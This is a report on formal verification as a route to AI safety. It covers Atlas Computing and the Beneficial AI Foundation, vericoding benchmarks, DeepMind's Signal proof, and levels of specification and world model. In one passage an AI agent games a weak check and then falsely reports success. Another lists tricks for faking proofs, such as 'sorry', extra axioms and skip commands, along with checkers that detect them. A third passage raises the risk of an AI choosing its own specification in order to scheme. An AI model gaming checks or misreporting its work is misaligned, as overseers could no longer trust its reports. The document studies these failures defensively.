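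Atlas could attempt all this with the models of 2024 and 2025. Its schedule consisted of a report due in May, prototypes due by the end of the year and a ten-month grant, whereas the main steps in the two research papers depend on AI that did not yet exist. Because Atlas's tasks were small, the roadmap's delay of a few months is weak evidence about when anyone could specify the behaviour of an advanced AI system, as on-time delivery would also have been. The prototype could have provided more useful evidence. If developers with no training in logic had been able to write good specifications with it, that would have begun to remove one of the main obstacles to wider use.

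### From building tools to finding people

In August 2025 Atlas Computing announced a new strategy of listing the most important neglected problems connected with powerful AI, along with possible solutions and the skills they required, and making it easy for specialists to start on them. Atlas needed a new focus because Miyazono had moved much of his work on formal verification and on controlling AI hardware to Convergent Research, where he had become a research fellow. That work had been much of what he did at Atlas. Convergent Research is a nonprofit that launches focused research organisations (FROs), which are nonprofit teams that each build a single tool or dataset too large for a university group. He moved the work because both areas made more sense at the scale of an FRO.

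On his website, Miyazono describes Atlas's current work similarly. Atlas starts with neglected, potentially catastrophic risks from AI, works out who is affected, who might pay and what the first steps would be, and finishes when a skilled leader with enough funding has taken the problem on full-time. An unofficial copy of Atlas's home page, *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, gives formal verification as an example of a problem Atlas has handled this way. According to the copy, Gross's experiments suggested that existing AI was good enough for meaningful progress, and he then left to found the company Theorem Labs. Miyazono was designing an FRO to build tools that generate and validate specifications.

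The new strategy kept the old one's idea of turning projects into separate teams. In April 2024 Atlas had said it would probably do this with its first two projects once they had made significant progress. Two teams left, but neither followed that route. Gross departed within months of arriving, and the other team came from a project that was not in the original plan. In July 2024 Atlas hired Mehmet Sencan for three months to prototype devices that would let inspectors track advanced chips, much as international inspectors track uranium. By March 2025 he and Atlas were turning the project into a company, Earendil, to develop detailed designs for security layers on chips, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

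The teams Atlas started were a fairly good result for its size, but part of its original purpose remained unmet. Late in 2025, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), the renamed newsletter on the field, said that someone should fund an organisation to work on "elicitation and validation", and asked whether anyone was doing so. Elicitation means getting people to state what they want precisely enough to formalise it, and validation means checking that the formal version matches. The newsletter asked this even though Atlas had planned tools for both since its first year and had a grant for them. Miyazono's proposed FRO would fill this gap if it gets funding.

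Atlas was short of money throughout. Its public accounts show that by 2026 it had raised $2.07 million and spent $1.90 million, leaving about $167,000. At its average rate of spending since April 2024, that would last two or three months. Atlas may have other funds, since it became a charity in its own right in 2025. The $2.07 million is less than a thirtieth of the £59 million that ARIA set aside for Safeguarded AI.

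Organisations that make proofs easier to produce were receiving much larger sums. Harmonic, a start-up with a theorem-proving AI called Aristotle, raised $120 million in a single round in 2025, nearly 60 times what Atlas had raised in total. Amazon promised long-term support to the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops the proof assistant Lean. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, this was the largest single donation in the nonprofit's history. Amazon has also given Atlas $75,000 since February 2026.

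The newsletter's author had warned earlier in 2025 that investment in formal methods would not improve AI security by default, because companies would apply their provers to whatever customers paid for unless someone directed them at problems in AI safety. A better prover still needs a specification of what to prove, so a shortage of funding for specifications could hold back the larger plan even as proofs become easier to produce.

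### The Beneficial AI Foundation's work on Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation has concentrated on existing software. Its largest project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presented it in Paris in April with members of the foundation's team. The plan has three stages, two of them divided:

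1. In stage 1A, researchers describe Signal's protocols mathematically. These are the rules by which two phones agree on secret keys and exchange messages. They also describe what an attacker can do, and prove that the protocols stay secure.
2. In stage 1B, they use Aeneas to translate individual functions from Signal's Rust code into Lean, and prove that each function does what it should.
3. Stage 2 connects the two, because a secure protocol is no help if the code carries out a different one.
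4. Stages 3A and 3B cover the management of whole messaging sessions and the way several protocols work in combination.

Tegmark's team set no dates or budget for the stages. In April 2026 it was inviting outsiders to help fill in specifications and proofs for functions in stage 1B. It listed collaborators from universities, Google, Microsoft and the security company Galois. The project's pace therefore depends partly on volunteers and on people whose employers have other priorities.

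Signal Shot can begin without waiting for more capable AI. The team said at the time that people write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable, quick to run and easy to maintain. The foundation wants to automate more of this. If machines can already do most of the proof-writing, as this division of labour suggests, Signal Shot's finish date will depend more on the hours experts spend on specifications and reviews than on proof-writing.

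The foundation's other main product, VeriLib, is meant to let people see how much of a program has been proved. The newsletter announced its public launch in the autumn of 2025, and by April 2026 the foundation was using it to display several projects. It addresses a practical problem. Some researchers prove Rust code correct where it stands, using a tool called Verus, while others translate it into Lean first, and the two methods record their results in incompatible formats. VeriLib handles them in four steps:

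1. One program reads the Rust code and maps which functions call which others.
2. Further programs record which functions have specifications and which have passed verification, in Verus or in Lean.
3. Another matches each Rust function with its Lean translation.
4. A final operation merges everything into one map.

The map also marks each statement that someone has assumed without proving. Lean allows this with the command "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. A project with many such gaps can look finished to an outsider, so showing them makes it easier to test a claim that software is "verified".

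The foundation and Atlas are not independent tests of the same idea. Lin, who worked on Atlas's roadmap, presented the next steps for Signal Shot, and Rademaker is listed as a Signal Shot collaborator with Atlas among his affiliations. Both organisations rely on Aeneas. The foundation has in effect continued part of what Atlas planned in 2024, with a specific program to verify and more people to do it.

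Finishing Signal Shot would show that a mixed team of people and AI can verify security software in everyday use, including that its code matches its abstract design. That would be strong evidence for the first part of the larger plan, code with proofs. But Signal is a favourable case for specifications, because cryptographers have spent decades defining what it means for a message to stay secret. Nobody has a comparable definition of what it means for an AI system to do no harm.

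## Checking whether AI can write software together with its proof

Signal Shot relies on AI to prove facts about functions that people have already specified. The plans in the two research papers need the same ability on a much larger scale, and usually need AI to write the code as well. Progress in AI helps more directly here than with the other four pieces of work, because the specification is given and a machine can check every attempt.

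The basic procedure is a loop. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used this version:

1. A language model receives a file with the specification and the definitions it uses. The file has holes where the code and the proof should go.
2. The model writes text for each hole.
3. A script searches the text for known tricks, such as a command that tells the checker to skip a proof. It then inserts the text into the original file, so the model cannot alter the specification.
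4. The proof checker runs on the completed file. If it accepts the file, the model has solved the task.
5. If the checker rejects the file, the model receives the error messages and tries again, for most tasks up to five attempts in all.

The model may rewrite both the program and the proof between attempts, so it can replace a fast algorithm with a slow one that is easier to prove correct, unless the specification rules that out.

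### Where attempts fail

Bursuc and colleagues found that models produced programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Loop invariants and helper lemmas in particular take ingenuity.

A program can find the largest number in a list by setting m to the first number, reading the others one by one, and replacing m whenever it finds a larger one. The specification requires the final m to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it. A prover can't follow the loop through lists of every possible length, so it needs an invariant, here "m is at least as large as every number read so far, and equals one of them". The prover then checks that the invariant holds at the start, when the program has read one number and m equals it; that if the invariant holds before a repetition, it holds afterwards; and that once the program has read the whole list, the invariant implies the specification.

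A correct program can't be proved correct with a poorly chosen invariant. Suppose a program loops through a list to find its largest number, keeping the largest so far in m. "m is in the list" stays true throughout, but it doesn't establish how m compares with the other numbers, so the last check fails. "m is at least as large as every number in the list" would imply the result, but it is usually false when the loop starts.

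A helper lemma is an extra statement that someone proves first and then uses in the main proof. One of the benchmark's tasks is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits, units first. The specification requires that

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b).

The natural method is to deal with the first digits and assume the result for the rest. But the first digits may leave a carry of 1, and the specification does not mention carries. The proof gets stuck until someone states a more general lemma about addition with a carry c:

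value(add(a, b, c)) = value(a) + value(b) + c.

Suppose the two lists have the same length, begin with the digits x and y, and continue with a′ and b′. Let s = x + y + c. The program writes the remainder of s divided by 2 and carries the quotient q. If the lemma holds for the shorter lists, the value of the result is (s − 2q) + 2(value(a′) + value(b′) + q). The q terms cancel, leaving s + 2·value(a′) + 2·value(b′), which is value(a) + value(b) + c. Setting c to 0 gives the original specification. The general statement is easier to prove than the special case c = 0, but the checker's error messages do not suggest it.

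### What the work costs people

The usual yardstick is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, verified 7,500 lines of C with 200,000 lines of handwritten Isabelle proof, or about 27 lines of proof for every line of code. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

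The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. Nine went into research, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and eleven into seL4 itself. Even counting only those eleven, the team verified just 700 or so lines of C per person-year. The team expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take six person-years.

The proof revealed 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and other methods had caught only 16. Keeping the proof up to date took a lot of work. One change to less than 5 per cent of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that much of the proof relied on.

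### The 2025 benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues, most of them at the Beneficial AI Foundation or MIT, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. About half were new or newly translated from other benchmarks. The researchers ran nine general-purpose models, with no special training, on the tasks that passed their quality checks.

| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
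|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The figures people usually quote, 82, 44 and 27 per cent, come from the last column. They are the share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved, and no single model came close. The Lean figures also leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, whose results Bursuc and colleagues reported separately.

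Dafny is easiest partly because its whole numbers can be of any size. Rust's have a fixed size, so the proof also has to show that no sum overflows. In Lean the model has to choose the proof steps itself, and Bursuc and colleagues suspected that most of the Lean in the models' training data was mathematics. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compared the three languages on matching specifications of classical algorithms and also found Dafny easiest, so differences between tasks don't fully explain the gap.

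Most tasks ask for a single function, and a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines. Longer solutions failed more often. Arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography depends on, was harder still. At least one model solved 48 per cent of these large-number tasks in Dafny, 13 per cent in Lean and 5 per cent in Rust.

In his November 2025 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that automatic verification had improved from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Those scores come from DafnyBench, an earlier and easier collection of 782 programs that supplies the code as well as the specification, so the model only adds the hints that Dafny needs to complete the proof. The 68 per cent is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, whereas the 96 per cent again combines several models. Claude Opus 4.1 alone reached 89 per cent, so the like-for-like rise is from 68 to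 89 per cent, which cut the failures by about two-thirds.

### What changed in 2026

Within eight months, a single model had solved nearly all the tasks in a large part of the Lean benchmark. Yao (2026) selected 423 of the benchmark's tasks for *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, leaving out sets whose specifications came mostly from informal descriptions or Python programs. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent of the selected tasks in the 2025 experiment. Under the same procedure, with at most five attempts and no reasoning before each answer, the newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent.

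He then let the model reason before answering and gave it a memory of its earlier attempts and the ability to search Lean's mathematical library for useful lemmas. With ten calls to the model per task, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 per cent, for about 15 cents a task at list prices. With 50 calls it solved 95.0 per cent, including 87 per cent of the large-number tasks.

So most of the gain came from how Yao used the model. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is rough because the 2025 paper doesn't record its reasoning settings, but the rise from 24.6 to 95.0 per cent happened with one model. The low Lean score of 2025 therefore understated what AI could do at the time, by an unknown amount. Model quality still mattered, since the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached only 57 per cent with the same 50 calls.

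By October, agents were also close to the maximum score on other tests. VeriSoftBench takes its proof tasks from software repositories, where a proof has to fit in with many existing definitions. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without any special tools solved between 93 and 100 tasks in a subset of 100. The result varied with the harness, the software that runs the model and passes messages to and from it. GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting solved 100 tasks in one harness and 67 in another. The study did not test the full set of 500 tasks, and the remaining ones may be harder.

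A test that every strong model passes can no longer show which model is better or how far their ability extends. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that generates new tasks automatically. It writes Rust programs, translates them into Lean with Aeneas, generates statements about them, and proves or refutes each statement. The system can produce any number of tasks, but they concern programs that AI wrote for the purpose.

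Proofs about existing software can be harder for AI to write. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested two reasoning models on a theorem from seL4. Both identified its source, but neither could correctly apply a specialised command that the seL4 proofs use, even after several rounds of error messages. One theorem is limited evidence, and models had improved by the autumn, but the test does show that a large project has its own tools and conventions, which a model has to learn before it can contribute.

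Benchmarks also tend to omit some of the hardest kinds of program. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that earlier benchmarks in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, consisted almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time. They left out two things that operating systems depend on, concurrency (several processes running at once) and detailed reasoning about memory that different parts of a program share and change.

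### From one function to twenty modules

A success rate per task can give a misleading idea of what happens in a larger program. Suppose a program has 20 modules and AI proves each with probability 0.82, the combined Dafny rate. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of proving all 20 is 0.82²⁰, or about 2 per cent. At 0.96 it is about 44 per cent. With the best single model's Dafny rate of 0.675, it is about 1 in 2,600. (The rise from 2 to 44 per cent does not measure progress, since the 0.96 comes from the easier task of adding hints to existing programs.)

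Independence is a poor assumption because the same people wrote a program's modules, using the same data structures and libraries. A model that can prove one module is therefore more likely to prove the next, which gives it a better chance of proving the whole program than if the modules were independent. In the extreme case, where a model proves either every module of a program or none, it would finish 82 per cent of programs.

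Dependencies between modules can also make proving the software harder. The proof of one module relies on the specifications of its neighbours. If one of those specifications turns out to be too weak, someone has to strengthen it and return to a module that seemed finished.

Retries make a bigger difference. The checker rejects bad proofs, so a team can run the model again on the modules that failed. With two independent attempts at each module, the chance of proving it rises from 0.82 to 1 − 0.18², or about 0.97, and the chance of proving all 20 rises to 52 per cent. With three attempts, the chance of proving all 20 is 89 per cent.

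But retries aren't independent either, as results on Yao's 62 large-number tasks show. GPT-5.4-mini solved 8 of them in its first ten calls and only 3 more in the next forty. The full GPT-5.4 had solved 12 after ten calls and 54 after fifty, and 30 of its successes came between the 20th and the 35th call. Yao suggests that a model may keep extending its first strategy for a long time before it tries another. Extra attempts therefore help a strong model, on problems within its reach, much more than they help a weak one.

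When people can help, the number of unproved modules is more useful than the chance of a perfect run. On average, 3.6 of the 20 modules would remain unproved at a success rate of 0.82 per module, and 0.8 modules at a rate of 0.96. An expert might finish such a module by supplying one missing invariant. If AI has already tried many times, though, the remaining modules will be the hardest, and the whole program can't have a security guarantee until all of them are proved.

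### Real code

The Beneficial AI Foundation's work on curve25519-dalek shows what a proof about real code looks like. This Rust library performs the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind Signal's keys. It calculates modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, with numbers far too big for a 64-bit processor to handle in one piece, so it stores each number in five parts:

a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄.

After a calculation, some parts may be too large, so one function moves the excess from each part to the next. Excess from the last part represents a multiple of 2²⁵⁵. Since 2²⁵⁵ leaves the same remainder as 19 when divided by p, the function multiplies that excess by 19 and adds it to the first part. The programmers wrote the function for speed, and its correctness is hard to see, but the specification that Tegmark and his team presented is short. It requires that, for every input, the output has the same remainder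 as the input modulo p, and that the output and each of its five parts stay within bounds.

The foundation is verifying the library twice, in Verus and in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a related test, Dalek Bench, in which models must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing repository.

Google DeepMind has since gone much further with Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a team there verified the cryptographic core of libsignal, the library inside the app, with a method called AlphaProof Code. The work went roughly as follows:

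1. People set the scope and wrote instructions for several kinds of AI agent, including specification writers and proof workers.
2. The agents described in Lean how the instructions of an Arm processor work, and how Linux runs a program.
3. People and agents together drafted specifications for Signal's cryptography. This stage produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol.
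4. The agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program, instruction by instruction, does what the specifications require. They flagged about 1 per cent of the code for people to review.

The proof is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The two bodies of Lean code together are more than 30 times as long as the seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since proofs about individual processor instructions are long-winded and there is little need for AI to keep its proofs short. Still, nobody had written security proofs by hand on close to this scale.

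DeepMind's proof is the strongest evidence so far that AI can supply the proofs for important software, but it covers an existing library rather than a new one written by AI. Tom's Hardware gives no figures for staff, time or computing costs, so the project's effort cannot be compared with seL4's 20 person-years. DeepMind has published the proof, so outsiders can run the checker, but they would also have to judge the specifications. The researchers say that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into the specifications.

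Smaller projects provide similar evidence. In 2025 Microsoft committed to verifying new Rust code in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how its staff now verify such code in Lean while developers are still writing it. Runtime Verification did similar work for the Ethereum Foundation. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated production cryptographic code into Lean and used two commercial AI provers to complete the proofs.

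One project allows a rough comparison with human effort. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that stops a program from using data in unsafe ways. The proof runs to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, about a quarter of the five to six months he estimated it would have taken without AI (Lean FRO, 2026). Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey, one of the field's leading experts, had to find the new proof strategies.

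Galois has set itself a more demanding test, using code that its staff did not write or choose for convenience. The code comes from WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel for private network connections. WireGuard's handshake, in which two computers agree on secret keys, is about 1,200 lines of C. Verifying it at seL4's rate would take one person nearly two years. Galois's *High Voltage* describes a plan to do so in days or weeks, with funding from the research organisation RAND. Galois is using established tools in Rocq, while the company Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean. They aim to prove that the handshake uses memory safely and follows its protocol, or else to document exactly where the tools fail. Galois has not reported an outcome on its project page.

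Galois is also building *Metron*, an ARIA-funded test to replace the public benchmarks on which AI already scores near 100 per cent. Experts write new tasks based on industrial systems and keep them private, so that no model can have seen them in training. The partners include the seL4 specialist Kry10. Galois argues that earlier tests relied too much on teaching examples and simple pass marks, and missed concurrency and interactions with operating systems. It has not yet released any scores, but they should be better evidence than further high scores on the public benchmarks.

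### Why mathematics is an imperfect guide

The most notable machine-checked proofs of 2026 are in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, that he had found with Claude, and published about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the nonprofit behind Lean ran the checker the next day and declared "full confidence" in the proof. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that AI agents at the start-up AxiomMath translated the Stacks Project, an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,650 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

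Verified programs need long proofs with many connected parts, which people used to have to write. AI can evidently now keep millions of lines consistent, and this is the one respect in which these results are relevant to software. The Stacks Project may be the closer parallel, since its thousands of definitions and theorems depend on each other much as the parts of a large program do.

Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for more than a century, and it takes up very little of those 17 million lines, so an expert can check it and leave the rest to the machine. But an application has no such statement until someone writes down how it should behave, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*. Even then, users and attackers may do things that its designers never considered.

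Programs, unlike theorems, also change after they are proved correct, and a model that can find a hard proof once is not necessarily good at repairing thousands of easy ones whenever a developer adds a feature. Models have also had less practice with verified code than with mathematics. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that Lean has many benchmarks for mathematics but only a handful for verified code, and warns that strong results in mathematics may not carry over. Signal's cryptography has long-established definitions, which put it somewhere between the two, so DeepMind's success there is weaker evidence about software such as a web browser.

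### How a claimed success can mislead

When a company announces that AI has verified a program, the claim may be true, but the specification may be weaker than people suppose. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions in the 2025 benchmark and judged that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had poor translations. Roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions were therefore valid proofs of something other than the intended task.

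*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports similar failures outside benchmarks. AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security programs in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. One program, an encoder for post-quantum cryptography, was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Another derived keys with two elements in the wrong order. Both had passed every proof. People can find such errors by comparing the program's output with known answers, connecting it to other implementations, reading the specification, or checking whether a deliberately wrong program also passes. Better provers do not solve the larger problem of whether a specification expresses what people meant.

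Unproved assumptions are easier to find. A model can leave a "sorry" in place, add the statement it needs as a new axiom, or define a command that makes a file compile without proving the theorem. *AXLE* (2026) describes a checking service that compares the finished theorem with the original and accepts only three standard axioms. Lean can also list every axiom behind a proof. That catches most tricks, but Lean lets programs insert statements without the usual checks, and *AXLE*'s service does not defend against this. Separate tools defend against it by rebuilding and checking everything from scratch.

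People have to run these checks themselves, because an AI's report of success is not evidence. In one of the Ada projects, an agent got round a weak check and then announced that it had succeeded. Axiom (a maker of cryptographic software, not AxiomMath) expects such behaviour. It lets its agents work for long periods, but uses a separate program to confirm that they have proved the original theorem.

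Leakage can inflate a benchmark score in two ways. First, models may have seen the solutions in training, in which case they should do noticeably worse on new or private tasks. Yao's tasks had been public since 2025, so GPT-5.4 could have seen some of them. But if it had memorised the answers, it should also have done well under the old procedure, where it barely improved on GPT-5. Second, the specification may contain the algorithm, so that the model only has to copy it. The program and the specification then look nearly the same. *WybeCoder* (2026) addresses this by requiring programs that use loops and changing variables, which differ in form from the specification. With 16 agents working on each task, GPT-5 solved 65 per cent of one such set.

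The last source of false confidence is code that the proof does not cover. The seL4 proof left out 1,200 lines that start the system and all 600 lines of assembly code. Projects that translate Rust into Lean have to trust the translator, because an error there would yield a correct proof about a different program. Klaus and colleagues write that AI output cannot compromise soundness in their pipeline, which is true of the proofs, because Lean checks them, but not of the translation. DeepMind avoided both the translator and the compiler, but has to trust its description of the processor instead. A careful project publishes a list of its assumptions, so a project without one gives readers a reason for doubt.

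### What was available by late 2026

By then, AI could write both the code and the proof for single functions of up to about 100 lines, given a precise specification, often for less than a dollar. For existing cryptographic libraries, it could write nearly all of the proof while experts supplied the specifications and reviewed the difficult parts. If the DeepMind result holds up, this already works for a program that millions of people use.

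There is much less evidence that AI can write large programs with proofs from scratch, verify operating systems and other concurrent software, or keep proofs up to date over years of changes. It is also unclear how well ordinary programmers could manage, since specialists led nearly all of the projects on real code. A plan that starts with cryptography or small security components no longer has to wait for better provers, but one that needs AI to rewrite an entire operating system with proofs still depends on an ability nobody has demonstrated.

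## Checking whether the specification and the world model can be written

Better provers don't help if the statement they prove is the wrong one. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the result must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

If the programmer also requires the result to be as long as the input, the program can still return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 3]. If she instead requires the same numbers to appear in both lists, it can drop the duplicate and return [1, 3]. She needs to require that each number occur exactly as often in the result as in the input. Only one ordered list meets that condition for any given input, so the specification now determines the output completely. It still doesn't limit how long the program takes or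 forbid it from sending a copy of the list to somebody else.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: There is no specification.
- Level 1: People judge the system by their intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: People write rules in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets them.
- Level 3: People write formal rules by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to state.
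- Level 4: The rules are in formal logic, but neural networks decide what some of the terms refer to.
- Level 5: AI assembles the specification from parts, and people audit every part.
- Level 6: People write formal rules by hand for safety in a comprehensive sense, which takes a lot of work.
- Level 7: The specification encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

A chatbot with the written rule "do not give harmful advice" is at Level 2, since the rule's meaning depends on how the model interprets it. An example of Level 4 is a household robot that must never press on a person with more than a set force. The limit is a number, but a neural network identifies people in the camera image. If the network mistakes a child under a blanket for a cushion, the robot can follow the rule and still hurt the child.

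Level 7 faces a non-technical difficulty, because humanity may have no consistent ranking of outcomes. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes one attempt at a formal definition, by which an AI shares humanity's values if it never reverses humanity's ranking of two outcomes. That is, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) must imply U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y), where U_H and U_A are the values that humanity and the AI assign to an outcome. But suppose three people rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no U_H can match all three majorities. People would first have to agree on how to settle such conflicts, which a more capable AI cannot do for them.

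The levels measure scope as well as rigour. A Level 3 specification can be exactly right about a small matter, such as who may log in to a computer, and useless for everything else. Between the extremes, the 2024 paper describes several ways to make a hard specification more manageable:

- Specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can say in formal terms which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but it is possible to say that the car must not hit one.
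- Ask for more than safety requires, for example that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world at all. This is easier to state than "harm", but it rules out a lot of useful work.
- Learn the rules from what people choose. The trouble is that many different sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may like tea or may be avoiding caffeine, and the difference matters once decaffeinated coffee is on offer.
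- Use a measurable stand-in for harm. A hospital system told to minimise recorded complications could send patients home before anyone records them. The harder an AI optimises, the more accurate the stand-in has to be.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely. "Keep the reservoir's water level between these two marks" meets this requirement, but "generate as much electricity as possible" does not, because the system could always generate a little more. Once the water is between the marks, the specification gives the AI no reason to do more.

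### Why people keep this task, and what AI can do to help

Tegmark and Omohundro divide creating verified code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving it correct. They would have AI do all of these except the specification, which humans would write, "assisted by AGI" to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. They say little about why. One possible reason is that a checker cannot catch a bad specification, so an AI that chose the specification could choose one that lets it pursue its own goals.

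Nora Ammann argues against fully automating world models for the same reason. AI's mistakes, or its scheming, would then pass into the guarantee, she writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who would still be able to audit everything.

Some of the work is political. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, specifications should encode how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The result might be a curve showing how many accidents of each size are tolerable per year. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", which are enforceable rules for changing other rules, such as a voting procedure. They expect the social design of these contracts to take "enormous work".

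For the technical part, Dalrymple and colleagues list three things AI could do: suggest specifications, criticise drafts, and find cases in which two candidates differ. Tegmark and Omohundro's own example of an easy specification shows how these would fit together. The rule is that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. Autoformalisation might turn it into either of these:

- When a session opens, the user has presented credentials that are valid at that moment.
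- At every moment while a session is open, the user's credentials are valid.

To show how the two versions differ, an AI could describe an employee who logs in at nine, loses her job at ten and is still reading files at eleven. The first version allows this and the second forbids it. A manager who cannot read formal logic can say at once which is right. An AI critic might then point out that neither version covers a thief who removes the disk and reads it on another machine.

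The formal sentence is easy to write, as Tegmark and Omohundro say, but choosing the right one takes some knowledge of how people use and attack computers. Cases that separate candidate specifications reveal only where the candidates differ, so if every candidate leaves out the stolen disk, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

The vericoding benchmark of 2025 gives a rough idea of how faithful such specifications are in practice. About a quarter of the successful solutions its makers inspected had specifications that were too weak or badly translated. That figure probably overstates the problem across the benchmark, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so turn up more often among the successes. But these specifications were mostly for single functions with a clear purpose. A specification for a whole application has many more places for a mistake, and often there is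 no agreed original to compare it with.

In early 2025, Ammann expected AI to soon help people write formal models, much as it already helped them write programs. She pointed to WorldCoder, a system that writes its model of an environment as code. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* treats as open the questions of which systems and behaviours people can model formally, and how humans and AI can work together to write and review formal documents. Atlas Computing's specification tool addressed the second question for computer code.

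### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models in the same way, by how much safety each kind would give:

- Level 0: There is no world model. The designers' assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: A trained black-box simulator predicts what will happen.
- Level 2: Machine learning generates models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models they already trust, such as those in the scientific literature.
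- Level 3: Human experts fully audit the models of cause and effect, which AI may have helped to write.
- Level 4: Someone proves that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: There is no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A model is a sound abstraction if it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't. Suppose a model records only that a room is between 20 and 25 degrees and that the temperature changes by at most one degree a minute. It can't predict the exact temperature in four minutes, but it can be used to prove that the room will still be below 30. The proof is valid if those limits are true, even though they are imprecise. Ammann calls such a model a "sound overapproximation", and most of her defence relies on this idea.

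One system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser model of the people around it. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and some functions of self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could model an economy or an ecosystem entirely by hand. They suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program with random choices in it. Experts could then audit the program, but it would still have to predict well, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider the main challenge.

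The alternative is to learn the model from data. Machine learning is prone to confident errors in new situations, and the theoretical remedy is to keep many theories, each weighted by how well it fits the evidence. Suppose an action's risk is one in a million under a theory with 95 per cent of the weight, and one in a hundred under another with 5 per cent. The combined risk is about one in 2,000, nearly all of it from the less likely theory. This caution is appropriate, but exact calculation over all theories is usually infeasible, and an approximation may miss the theory that accounts for most of the risk.

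Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic. The 2024 paper acknowledges in a footnote that toxicity depends on what human cells contain, which researchers have to measure because they can't deduce it from physical laws.

### Passwords, DNA and advice

Login security needs the least modelling. The specification covers the computer's inputs and outputs, and the world model is mainly a list of what an attacker can do. Omohundro wrote in a comment on Ammann's post that proofs about software are enough as long as attackers use only the digital channels. Physical attacks also require a model of the device. A fraudster who talks an employee into revealing a password does not violate the specification, because he logs in with valid credentials.

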